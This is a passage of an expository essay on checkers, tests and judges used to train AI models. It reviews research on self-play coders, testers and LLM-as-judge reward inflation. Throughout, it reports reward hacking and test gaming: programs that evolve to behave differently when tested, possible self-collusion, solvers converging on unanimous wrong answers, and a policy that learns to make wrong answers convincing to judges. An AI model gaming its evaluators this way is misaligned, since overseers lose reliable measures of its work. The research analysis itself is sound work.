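One way to check the second part would be to sort the input with another program and compare the results, but then someone has to trust the other program. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* gives a method that avoids sorting. If the input is a₁, …, a_N and the output is b₁, …, b_N, define

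P(x) = (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N) and Q(x) = (x − b₁)(x − b₂)…(x − b_N).

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so if the lists contain the same numbers, P and Q are equal everywhere. If the lists differ, P and Q can agree at only a few values of x. For the input 3, 1, 2 and the output 1, 2, 2, the difference Q(x) − P(x) is (x − 1)(x − 2), which is zero only at x = 1 and x = 2. At x = 5, P is 24 and Q is 36, so the output is wrong.

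The checker therefore counts the numbers in both lists, picks x at random from a large set and compares P(x) with Q(x). If two lists of length N have different contents, P − Q has degree at most N − 1, so it is zero at no more than N − 1 points. If x is chosen from S values, the probability of a false pass is at most (N − 1)/S. For a list of 1,000 numbers and a billion possible values of x, that is about one in a million, and checking a second random point reduces it to about one in a trillion. With exact arithmetic, the check never produces a false alarm.

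The checker has to change the value of x. Suppose it always used x = 1. For any input that contains a 1, P(1) is zero, so a program could return a list of ones of the right length. That output would be in order and Q(1) would also be zero, so it would pass. An optimiser could learn this trick because the checker would make the same error every time. If the checker draws a new x at random after it receives each output, no wrong answer can rely on passing. So changing the evaluator can protect a verdict as well as improve the choice of inputs. Here the change doesn't have to respond to the program, and it works only because the test already describes the right answer completely.

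This is an example of program checking, which Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). A programmer who can't prove that a program is correct can still check each answer it produces. Mori and Itoh's *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* defines a checker informally. If the program is correct, the checker must report that with high probability on every input, and if the program is incorrect, the checker must report that with high probability. The UC Davis lecture is more specific about the second requirement. Its checker for matrix multiplication has to detect an error only in the product of the two matrices it receives. The checker doesn't have to rule out errors on untried inputs, which was the hard part of certifying a sorting network.

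Such checks work in practice as well as in theory. A technical report by Deavours describes a working checker for sorting programs. It compares the input with the output by using hash functions, which reduce data to short numerical fingerprints.

### Programs without a checker

Sorting is unusual because its specification fits in one sentence. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker observed that software testers generally assume someone can tell whether an output is right, and argued that this assumption is often unrealistic. She called a program non-testable if its output cannot be checked or would take an extraordinary amount of time to check.

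Engineers might write a program to calculate how far a new bridge will sway in a storm because they don't know the answer. If it returns 40 kilometres, they know it is wrong, but if it returns 30 centimetres, they may have no way to tell whether the answer should have been 45. They have a partial checker, which catches absurd answers but can accept a wrong answer that is plausible.

Much automatic testing relies on checks of this sort. Weimer remarks that often the only rule is that a program should not crash. A sorting program that always returned an empty list would pass that check too. Some researchers try to infer a specification from what existing programs usually do, which he compares to learning English grammar from student essays. Common behaviour may still be wrong. He proposes generating test inputs together with partial descriptions of correct behaviour, since complete descriptions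 are too much to expect. This would clearly help a human programmer, but in a training loop the optimiser can still exploit whatever the description leaves out.

### Fair tests and hidden tests

Sorting also makes it safe to let a parasite choose any input it can represent, because every list of 16 numbers has a correct order that a good network should find. In other tasks, it is less clear which inputs a program should handle. For example, 1500 was a leap year under the Julian calendar, which Europe used at the time, but not under the modern rule. A parasite rewarded for causing failures will tend to find such cases, and someone then has to decide whether a leap-year program should be expected to handle them.

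Lehman and colleagues describe a similar dispute that nobody had foreseen. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe competition on an infinite board. One program had evolved to place its opening move very far away. Its opponents enlarged their internal boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The move was legal and the crashes were real, so the verdict was correct under the rules, but it may not have revealed anything about the losing programs' skill at tic-tac-toe.

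A good test also has to resemble real use closely enough that the host can't behave well only during the test. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in self-copying programs, wanted to keep his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose. He had been using the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

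Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but the programs evolved to only sometimes carry out the tasks that sped up copying. A program that carried them out half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

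A sorting network makes no random choices and keeps no memory of earlier lists, so the same list always produces the same output, in a test or in use. It may sort every list in its tests and still fail on others, but testing it on those other lists will expose the failure. Some language models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

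Sorting networks therefore give a changing evaluator five advantages:

1. The verdict is exact. An output is in order or it isn't, and the network can't tamper with the check.
2. The verdict is cheap. It takes one pass along the output, even when certifying the whole network would be impractical.
3. The specification is complete. A network can only rearrange its input, so an output that is in order is correct.
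4. Every input is a fair test. A parasite can't earn a reward by choosing a list that a correct network would fail to sort.
5. The host can't tell a test from real use. It treats a given list the same way in both.

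## Programs trained against tests that models write

Unlike a test for a sorting network, a test for an ordinary program includes an expected output, which its author can get wrong. Suppose a leap-year test inputs 1900 and expects "yes". Every correct program fails it, and any program that omits the rule about century years passes. A parasite that can write such tests can make a host fail without finding a fault in it.

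When language models write faulty tests, the mistake is usually in the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write tests for seven collections of programming problems, and then examined each faulty test by hand. In every collection, wrong expected outputs accounted for about 80% or more of the faulty tests, and unsuitable inputs accounted for the rest.

The share of faulty tests depends heavily on the model. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), about half of the generated tests failed, and the researchers suspected wrong expected outputs were the main reason. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), which covers some newer models, 13.4% of GPT-5.4's tests were unusable for various reasons, compared with 65.3% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's. Wrong expected outputs accounted for 623 of the 14,320 tests, or about 4%.

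If a test's expected output repeats a fault in the program, the test passes and nobody notices the fault, whereas a test that fails on a correct program at least produces a visible failure. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an earlier study of tests that models wrote from faulty code. The tests repeated the faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, lists the correctness of expected outputs as a central challenge.

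### Teaching a model to write useful tests

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write both programs and tests for them, a method they call CURE. For each programming problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The problem also comes with ground-truth tests, which the researchers treat as correct. A computer runs every program on every test and records the results in a table with a row for each program and a column for each test. A program counts as correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests.

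The coder's reward is the number of ground-truth tests that its program passes. The model's own tests don't affect this reward, so a wrong expected output in one of them can't directly mislead the coder. CURE needs no correct programs to learn from, as Wang and colleagues stress, but it does need correct tests. The generated tests become useful after training, when the model can write several programs for a new problem and submit the one that passes the most tests.

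The tester needs a reward too. A simple one would give 1 for any test that all the correct programs pass. This discourages wrong expected outputs, but a test that every program passes, correct or not, also gets the full reward. "2024, yes" would score as much as "1900, no" and is easier to get right, so the simple reward favours trivial tests.

CURE's reward comes from asking how well the tests would choose between programs. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. Let p be the share of generated tests that are correct, g the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and h the chance that it passes an incorrect test. On average, each test puts a correct program ahead of a wrong one by

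μ = p(1 − g) − (1 − p)h.

Correct tests that catch the wrong program add p(1 − g) to μ, and incorrect tests that favour the wrong program subtract (1 − p)h. If μ is above zero, a large enough set of independent tests will almost always rank the correct program higher. If μ is below zero, adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to be chosen.

The reward estimates how much each test adds to μ. If all the correct programs pass a test, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails it, the test loses a point for each wrong program that passes. Suppose that six of 16 leap-year programs are correct, seven accept every year divisible by 4, and three reject every century year:

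| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, yes | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1900, no | 6 of 6 | 3 of 10 | 1 | 7 |
| 2000, yes | 6 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 1900, yes | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 0 | −7 |
| 2000, no | 0 of 6 | 3 of 10 | 0 | −3 |

The simple reward gives the three correct tests the same score, while CURE's reward is higher for the ones that expose more faulty programs. CURE's reward still depends on having some correct programs in the table, because if all 16 are wrong, nothing in the table can show that a test's expected output is wrong.

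Wang and colleagues compared the two rewards over 100 training steps. With the simple reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones. CURE's reward reduced these figures to 36.5% and 9.1%. At those rates, μ is positive under the simple reward if more than about 20% of the tests are correct, and under CURE's if more than about 13% are.

So the tests can pick the right program even when most of them are wrong. An incorrect test does harm only when a wrong program makes the same mistake, which rarely happens when there are many possible outputs. With yes-or-no answers, it happens whenever the test and the program are wrong about the same input, as in the last two rows of the table. Wang and colleagues mention this exception. Their proof also assumes the tests are independent, which won't hold if the model misreads a problem the same way every time.

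Across five benchmarks, CURE raised the accuracy of the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models' tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points, and the accuracy of a single program by 5.3 points. When the model used 16 of its own tests to choose among 16 programs, accuracy rose by 9.0 points. The gain in test accuracy could partly reflect easier tests, as it did for Liang and colleagues, but tests that had only become easier would not have helped much with choosing programs.

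In a further experiment, a trained tester supplied all the reward for another model. Over 150 steps, that model improved about as much as one trained on ground-truth tests. Model-written tests can therefore train a coder, but this tester had itself learned from ground-truth tests and did not adapt to the coder during the experiment.

### A tester that tries to break the program

In *Code-A1*, a different group, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), came closer to Hillis's design. They trained two separate models that started as copies of the same one. The coder writes programs, and the tester reads each program and writes tests meant to make it fail.

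The coder and tester are separate models to prevent what the paper calls self-collusion. A single model that can see its own program might write easy tests for it and collect the coder's reward. The single-model system in the comparison avoids this by hiding the program from the model when it writes tests, so the experiment doesn't measure how often collusion would occur.

Every problem comes with a reference program that the researchers treat as correct. The computer runs this program on each proposed input and discards the test if the program crashes or the input is a repeat. If only the expected output is wrong, the computer replaces it with the reference program's answer and keeps the test. A wrong expected output therefore never reaches the coder, but it does lower the tester's reward.

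Tests that a program has failed go into a "Mistake Book", and later programs for the same problem are run against them. A test is removed once programs have passed it often enough. This guards against the kind of cycling seen in early experiments with cellular automata.

Let H be the share of old tests from the book that a program passes, N the share of new tests it passes, and V the share of the new tests that were valid as the tester wrote them. When the book contains tests for the problem, the rewards are

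coder: (H + N)/2

tester: αV + (1 − α)(H − N + 1)/2, with α = 0.5.

If the program passes 60% of the old tests and 20% of the new ones, and four of the five new tests are valid, the tester's reward is 0.75. If all five are valid but so easy that the program passes them all, the reward is 0.65. When the weight α was 1, the tester learned to write trivial tests, and when it was 0, its training became erratic.

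The table gives the average score on three programming benchmarks for three sizes of model:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Fixed tests supplied with the problems | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model, tester can't see the program | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 beat training on fixed tests at all three sizes, but by only 0.35 to 1.01 points. Fixed tests gave most of the improvement over the untrained model. Each score averages 32 answers per problem but seems to come from a single training run, so the smaller leads could be chance, though it is somewhat reassuring that all three favor Code-A1.

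Wang and colleagues then tested the smallest model with parts of the method removed. When they hid the program from the tester, the coder's average fell to 55.00, which is worse than with fixed tests. Rewarding failures did not help here unless the tester could see the program. Without the Mistake Book, the average was 55.78.

They also tried a tester that proposed only inputs and left every expected output to the reference program. This version is the most like Hillis's, in which the parasite looks for failures and an exact checker judges them. The coder averaged 56.59, almost as good as with the full method, but the accuracy of the tester's complete tests on a separate benchmark fell from 27.05% to 11.18%. Training the tester to predict outputs seems to have improved its own tests much more than it improved the coder.

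In perhaps the most informative comparison, a new coder trained on a fixed set of tests written by the trained tester. That coder averaged 56.75, against 56.95 when the tests kept changing. With tests from a tester that had only imitated existing tests, the coder scored 56.22. So adversarial training produced better tests, but changing them during the coder's training added very little.

In one example, the problem is to find every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without listing any set twice. One of the coder's programs could list the same set twice, yet it passed all eight supplied tests. After training, the tester proposed the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0, which exposes the fault.

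The same example shows how a reference program can cause false alarms. The problem doesn't specify an order for the answers, but the test requires the program's list to match the reference program's exactly, so a correct program that gives the same sets in a different order would fail. This does little harm because the coder can easily learn the expected order, but learning that convention doesn't correct any fault in its program.

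Code-A1 relies heavily on its reference programs. Even after training, its largest tester was only about 37% accurate on the separate benchmark. If its tests are that unreliable during training too, most of them would mislead the coder without the reference programs to correct them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be used without a reference program.

### Screening tests without a reference program

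*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) avoids wrong expected outputs by having its adversary write only inputs. A program fails if it crashes or doesn't finish in time. This check accepts any wrong answer that arrives on time, so ACE also uses ground-truth tests when it selects programs for further training. After five rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 41.7% to 46.7% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 37.5% on another.

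An input can still break the problem's rules, for example by being zero when the problem requires a positive number. Huang and colleagues discard such inputs. They also discard any test that every program fails, because those tests are usually invalid.

*CoSPlay* (2026) points out that a test no program passes may be a good test of a fault they all share. ACE's second filter keeps a test that 15 of 16 programs fail but discards one that all 16 fail, so it can't correct the most widespread faults, which Hillis thought parasites were good at attacking.

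*BACE* (2026) takes a less drastic approach, giving each program and each test a probability of being correct and updating these probabilities as the results come in.

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a coder and a tester together without correct programs or correct tests. A selection rule uses the table of results to select a group of programs and tests that agree with one another. Programs in the group earn a reward, and so do tests that one of those programs passes.

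A tester could exploit this by writing a test that always passes. Fan and colleagues therefore make small changes to one of the selected programs and reward the tester for each altered version that fails the test. They raise the weight of this second reward from 1.0 to 1.5 during training, so the tester learns to write valid tests before focusing on demanding ones.

This improved one 7-billion-parameter model's programming score by 14.5% relative to its starting score, without any labelled answers. That counts against the claim that tests that change help only when their verdicts are reliable. But Fan and colleagues found that the selection rule became less accurate as the coder and tester changed, which made the rewards noisier. Recalibrating the rule with as few as ten labelled problems increased the gain to 21.6%, close to the result of training with correct tests.

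### Screening the questions or grading the answers

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied how tests were screened and how answers were graded, each separately. It followed the design of *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a single model is both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python function and an input for it, and the solver has to predict the output. Running the function gives the right answer. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, which makes it a parasite in Hillis's sense.

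Three things could vary:

- **The gate** decides which questions enter the training pool. When it is on, the computer runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs succeed and give the same output. When it is off, it admits anything in the right format.
- **The solver's reward** can be true or self-consistent. A true reward pays for matching the program's real output. A self-consistency reward takes 16 answers to the same question and pays each one according to how many agree with it. If 12 of them are "7", each of those earns 0.75, whatever the program really returns.
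- **The proposer's reward** can measure the solver's success against the real output or against the output that the proposer claims. Using the claimed output brings back the problem of the wrong expected answer, because a proposer that makes a false claim scores well when the solver is right.

Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight combinations with a 4-billion-parameter model. They repeated them in a small language made for the purpose, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, if x = 2 and y = 3, MAX(x, MUL(x, y)) is 6. An expression in this language has at most one possible value. On held-out questions, the untrained model scored about 0.14 in Python and about 0.53 in the small language.

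| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Self-consistency | Real output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Self-consistency | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Self-consistency | Real output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Self-consistency | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

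In Python, every run improved greatly with the gate on and fell almost to zero without it, even when both rewards used the real output. The same pattern appeared in two other Python tasks, predicting a function's input and writing programs.

The ungated solvers trained with a self-consistency reward learned to give the same answer repeatedly. When all 16 answers to a question match, each receives the maximum reward, whether or not it is correct. Within about 200 steps, the solvers' reward was close to 1 while their true accuracy was close to 0.

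The ungated solvers with a true reward failed for another reason. The proposer began to write programs whose output depended on things the solver couldn't know. For example, Python can print the members of a set in a different order each time it runs, so a prediction that is right for one run can be wrong for the next. F then has no single value, and running the program isn't an exact checker. The ungated pool could also contain programs that crashed and had no output to predict. The experiment doesn't show how much each kind of program contributed to the failure.

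Programs in the small language can't produce ambiguous outputs. In that language, ungated solvers trained with a true reward stayed near their starting level, while those trained with a self-consistency reward still got worse. Ambiguous programs are therefore a plausible cause of the true-reward failures in Python, but they can't be the only cause of the self-consistency failures.

Each score in the small language comes from 150 questions, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. The gated scores of 0.60 to 0.63 are therefore not clearly better than the starting 0.53, or than the 0.58 that one ungated run achieved. The fall to 0.18 is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions.

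### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues then varied the gate's leak rate, which is the probability that it admits a program that fails its check. They trained at seven rates from 0 to 100%. They based the solver's reward on self-consistency and the proposer's on claimed outputs, so neither reward used the truth.

At a leak rate of 5%, accuracy on held-out Python questions hardly changed, going from 0.674 to 0.668, but on the training questions the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average, which included easier and less closely related questions, was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so comparing only those two averages would not have revealed the collapse.

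The share of bad questions in the pool depends on both the leak rate and what the proposer writes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 proposed programs should fail the check. A 5% leak admits 30 of them alongside the 400 good ones, so 7% of the new questions are bad. A 40% leak admits 240, so 38% are bad. If the proposer starts writing a much higher proportion of bad programs, the same leak rate produces a much higher share of bad questions.

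Pu and colleagues compare this with Rad and colleagues' theory that training succeeds as long as J, a measure of the checker's accuracy, is above zero. A gate that admits all good programs and a share ε of bad ones has J = 1 − ε, so training collapsed somewhere between J = 0.8 and J = 0.6. Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play needs a better checker than training on fixed questions does. They may be right, because bad questions can influence what the proposer writes next. But the two thresholds aren't directly comparable, because J measures errors in grading answers in Rad and colleagues' theory and errors in admitting questions here. The solver's answers were graded by agreement throughout.

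In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked at 5%. By step 450, accuracy had dropped to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict gate. Yet the earlier run that leaked at 5% from the beginning finished at 0.668. A late leak may be more harmful, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference. Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the exact thresholds are less certain than the large contrast between a working gate and none.

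The same caution applies to what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. With the gate off and a self-consistency reward for the solver, the Python run collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used real outputs. They suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to learn to give a unanimous wrong answer. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on how quickly two runs collapsed, and both finished near zero. In the small language, the solver finished at 0.38 when the proposer had access to the truth, compared with 0.18 when it didn't. Giving the proposer the truth doesn't protect a solver that has no access to it, but it is unclear whether doing so usually makes things worse.

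### Why agreement was good enough

The gated runs challenge the claim about reliable verdicts, because screening the questions mattered far more than grading the answers accurately. The solver reached 0.67 with a self-consistency reward, close to the 0.71 it reached with a true reward. In one of these runs, the proposer's reward didn't use real outputs either.

When a question has a definite answer, agreement can indicate which answer is right. Suppose five of the 16 answers are right and the other 11 are wrong in 11 different ways. Each right answer earns 5/16 and each wrong one 1/16, so training favours the right answer even though most answers are wrong. But if six of the wrong answers are the same, each of those earns 6/16 and training favours that answer instead. The self-consistency reward therefore makes repeatable errors, but it may often be right about the questions a gate admits.

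Part of the rise from 0.14 may also have come from learning to give answers in the expected form rather than from better reasoning about programs, since the untrained model had not learned to follow instructions. Training on agreement could teach both, and the paper doesn't separate the two gains.

The gate doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. A solver that answered "0" to every question would still be perfectly consistent and earn the full reward. The gated solvers didn't do this in runs of up to 700 steps, but the reward doesn't prevent it. Pu and colleagues note that other researchers have found that rewards of this kind fail when a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

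The experiment also does not show that changing the questions helped, because it did not include a comparison with a fixed set of screened questions. In the gated run with true rewards, the solver improved rapidly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still adding new problems. The solver then learned more slowly from old problems and stopped improving after about step 440. By the end of the strictly gated run without true rewards, fewer than 1% of the proposer's questions were entering the pool.

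So the study weakens the strict version of the claim but doesn't refute the claim itself. An evaluator can misjudge many individual answers and still be useful if something else keeps out questions with no definite answer.

### What the gate has to know

The gate in these experiments ran the program, so it had the correct answer to every question it admitted. Pu and colleagues deliberately left those answers out of the solver's reward, which a developer with such a gate would have no reason to do. The result helps explain why training succeeds or collapses, but it doesn't show how to train without running programs.

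Their gate also dealt with an easier problem than the one in CURE or Code-A1. If the task is to predict what a program will return, the program itself defines the right answer, so the gate only has to check that the output is repeatable. That check isn't enough when a program is supposed to meet a written description. The test "1900, yes" gives the same result every time, so this gate would admit it. Rejecting it requires ground-truth tests, a reference program or some other knowledge of what the description means.

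Software repositories can sometimes supply that knowledge, because they contain programs that already work. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model introduces a bug into a repository and weakens the tests that would have caught it. The same model must then repair the code, using the removed tests as its specification. When the instructions for creating bugs were simple, the bugs soon became superficial one-line changes, which had definite answers but were poor tasks to learn from. *SWE-growth* (2026) also injects bugs into repaired code and has a second, unchanging model attempt each repair under the same limits, since a success shows that the task was at least possible.

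Physics simulators can similarly supply correct answers outside programming. In *PhysEvolve*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model propose small scenes with moving objects and answer questions about them, while a simulator computed what would happen. Their first version gave partial credit for close predictions. The reward rose steadily, but the share of exactly correct answers stayed near zero. Poor grading misdirected the training even though the simulator had computed the right answers. This is evidence against the broader conclusion of Pu and colleagues that reward design is secondary.

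The revised version uses multiple-choice questions and rewards the model only for choosing the correct option. For questions about what would happen if an object were missing, the simulator runs the scene with and without that object. The revised version also drops questions whose answers aren't unique or depend on too small a difference, such as a speed gap of less than 0.30 metres per second. After training, the model improved by 8.8 percentage points on one set of questions about thrown objects. On a test with fluids, cloth and other materials missing from its training, it improved by 7.4 points on questions about removing an object.

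Where neither a program nor a simulator can run, the check would have to be another model's prediction. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) tried this for software tests in *RM -RF*. Their model reads a test and predicts whether it will run successfully, reach new parts of the code and catch more of the faults introduced on purpose. The model learned from tests that the researchers had already run. Its average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false reports, was 0.69 out of 1.

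A gate like that could be more dangerous than we would expect from the leak rates. Pu and colleagues let bad questions through at random, but a predictive model is likely to repeat its mistakes. A proposer that gets more reward when the solver fails could therefore learn to write the bad questions that the model wrongly accepts.

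## Judges that have no answer key

For many requests to a language model, nobody has a program or an answer key to check the response, so developers often ask another language model, or the same one, whether it is correct. Such a judge is cheap to run and can score any answer, which makes it a convenient source of reward. But people mostly use judges for answers they can't check themselves, so it is hard to tell whether the scores still reflect correctness after a model has trained on them.

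In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) got round this by using questions that have an answer key and hiding it. The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each training problem, then judged them itself under instructions to grade strictly and solve the problem independently. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. The model in training, called the policy, had to reply in a short fixed format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low.

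The answer key was used only to audit the results, and neither the policy nor the judge had access to it. On 1,319 problems outside the training set, the judge passed 71.6% of answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, averaged over three runs. The share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Longer runs of five rounds, audited on 128 problems, gave similar results.

Most of the change was in the wrong answers. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% after it. The new wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was still wrong. The experiment had no parasite, meaning that nothing was rewarded for making the policy fail, so it tests only the verdict.

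### The gap between passing and being correct

Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the judge's false-alarm rate and b its false-pass rate. The judge passes a share c(1 − a) of all answers rightly and (1 − c)b wrongly. Subtracting c gives the amount by which its pass rate overstates accuracy:

gap = c(1 − a) + (1 − c)b − c = (1 − c)b − ca.

Before training, the share of correct answers (c) was 0.209. The judge passed 0.651 of the wrong answers (b) and failed about 0.036 of the correct ones (a). False passes added 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.515 to the pass rate and false alarms subtracted 0.008, which gives the observed gap of 0.507 between the pass rate and the true accuracy. In the run for which Zhou gives a full breakdown, training raised b to 0.906 and hardly changed anything else, so the gap grew to about 0.72. The gap after training averaged 0.735 over the three runs.

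Since b can't be more than 1 and a can't be less than 0, the gap can't be more than 1 − c. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but as long as c is the current accuracy, no experiment could break it. It only means that a judge can't pass more than 100% of the answers. It would be possible to break the version that uses accuracy before training, if training made the policy less accurate. The useful information is how close the gap came to its limit:

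| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4 billion parameters, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4 billion parameters, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

When the policy could reason before answering, there was little inflation, and on TruthfulQA the judge slightly understated accuracy. The judge was still unreliable on the third row's problems, where it accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. Only about 16% of the answers there were wrong, so the wrong answers it accepted made up about 8.9% of all answers (0.164 × 0.54). If the same judge kept accepting half of all wrong answers, inflation would return on problems the policy usually got wrong.

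The inflation didn't always appear at low accuracy either. Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The gap grew from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63 in three of five runs and didn't grow in the other two. A Llama model that judged itself showed a weaker effect. At the start, it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, so training had fewer accepted errors to reinforce.

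The judge's reward caused the inflation, not training of this kind in general. Zhou tested this by keeping the data and the algorithm but rewarding exact matches with the answer key. The gap then moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03, whereas under the judge's reward the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. Because even a perfectly accurate reward raised accuracy by only 0.03, there was little accuracy to gain in these short runs. The flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how much a judge's reward could improve a model that had more to learn.

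Rad and colleagues' theory of noisy checkers, which uses J = 1 − a − b, would predict that a model can learn from this judge, because its J started at 0.313, well above zero. But the theory assumes that the error rates are fixed, and here the policy could raise b by changing what its wrong answers looked like. By the end, J had fallen to 0.059.

### Other judges and panels

A second judge might notice what the first one missed. Zhou gave the answers from before and after training to several judges that had taken no part in it:

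| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own model (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers than before, including judges from other companies' model families and one over three times the policy's size. Llama was the least affected, so some of the inflation may be specific to Qwen's judgments. More than half of the drop in Llama's J occurred because it rejected more of the correct answers, which is easy to miss when focusing on false passes.

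The panel of three accepts an answer only if all its members do. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than the 57% that Llama accepted alone, and it rejected about 36% of the right ones.

Zhou offers a proof that panels can't escape this problem if their members respond to the same signal. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge alone accepts half of the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer one time in eight. In fact the joint rate is

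0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.365,

because they tend to fail together. If training makes all the wrong answers convincing, it rises to 0.9³, or 73%.

In general, let s measure how convincing a wrong answer looks, and let q₁(s), q₂(s) and q₃(s) be the judges' chances of accepting it. If all three increase with s, and the judges' errors are otherwise independent, then

E[q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] E[q₂(s)] E[q₃(s)],

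where E is the average over wrong answers. A majority vote has a related weakness. Under any rule where an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection, making wrong answers more convincing can't lower the share that get through.

The proof is sound, but its most important assumption is that every judge goes by how convincing an answer looks, which wouldn't hold for a panel with one member that did the arithmetic properly. The measured effect is also smaller than the theory suggests. If the judges had made unrelated mistakes at their individual rates after training, the panel would still have passed about 47% of the wrong answers, compared with the actual 55%. Most of the panel's failures came from each judge having become too lenient towards these answers.

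Training the policy directly on the panel's verdicts raised the panel's false-pass rate from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%. Accuracy didn't change. Zhou also asked a single judge to work out the solution itself and reject the answer when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

### Committing to an answer first

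A small change in procedure cut that 71.9% to 1.2%. The judge still saw the policy's answer, but it had to write "My answer:" and its own number before comparing the two, and it could accept only if they matched. On the 128 audited problems, a rate of 1.2% is roughly one wrong answer. Zhou got nearly the same rates on all 1,319 problems by hiding the policy's answer from the judge, which still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

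Suppose the correct answer is 42 and the policy gives 36. An ordinary judge has to find the mistake in tidy working that ends in 36. A judge that has already committed to 42 only has to notice that the answers differ. It can give a false pass only by reaching 36 itself, so if its answer doesn't depend on the policy's, its false-pass rate can't exceed its error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so its maximum false-pass rate would be 7%. The judge that Zhou had only told to recompute the solution had a false-pass rate ten times that high, so it can't have been solving the problems independently.

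In the runs with Gemma as the policy, the committing judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while the ordinary judge was limited to 256. Some of the improvement in those runs may have come from the extra reasoning.

Zhou then used the matching rule as the reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the policy had no false passes to learn from. Accuracy stayed about the same.

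The method needs a question with one right answer, in a form that can be matched. Mathematics suits it because every correct solution gives the same number. If a judge wrote its own best man's speech before hearing someone else's, the two would never match, however good the other speech was. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

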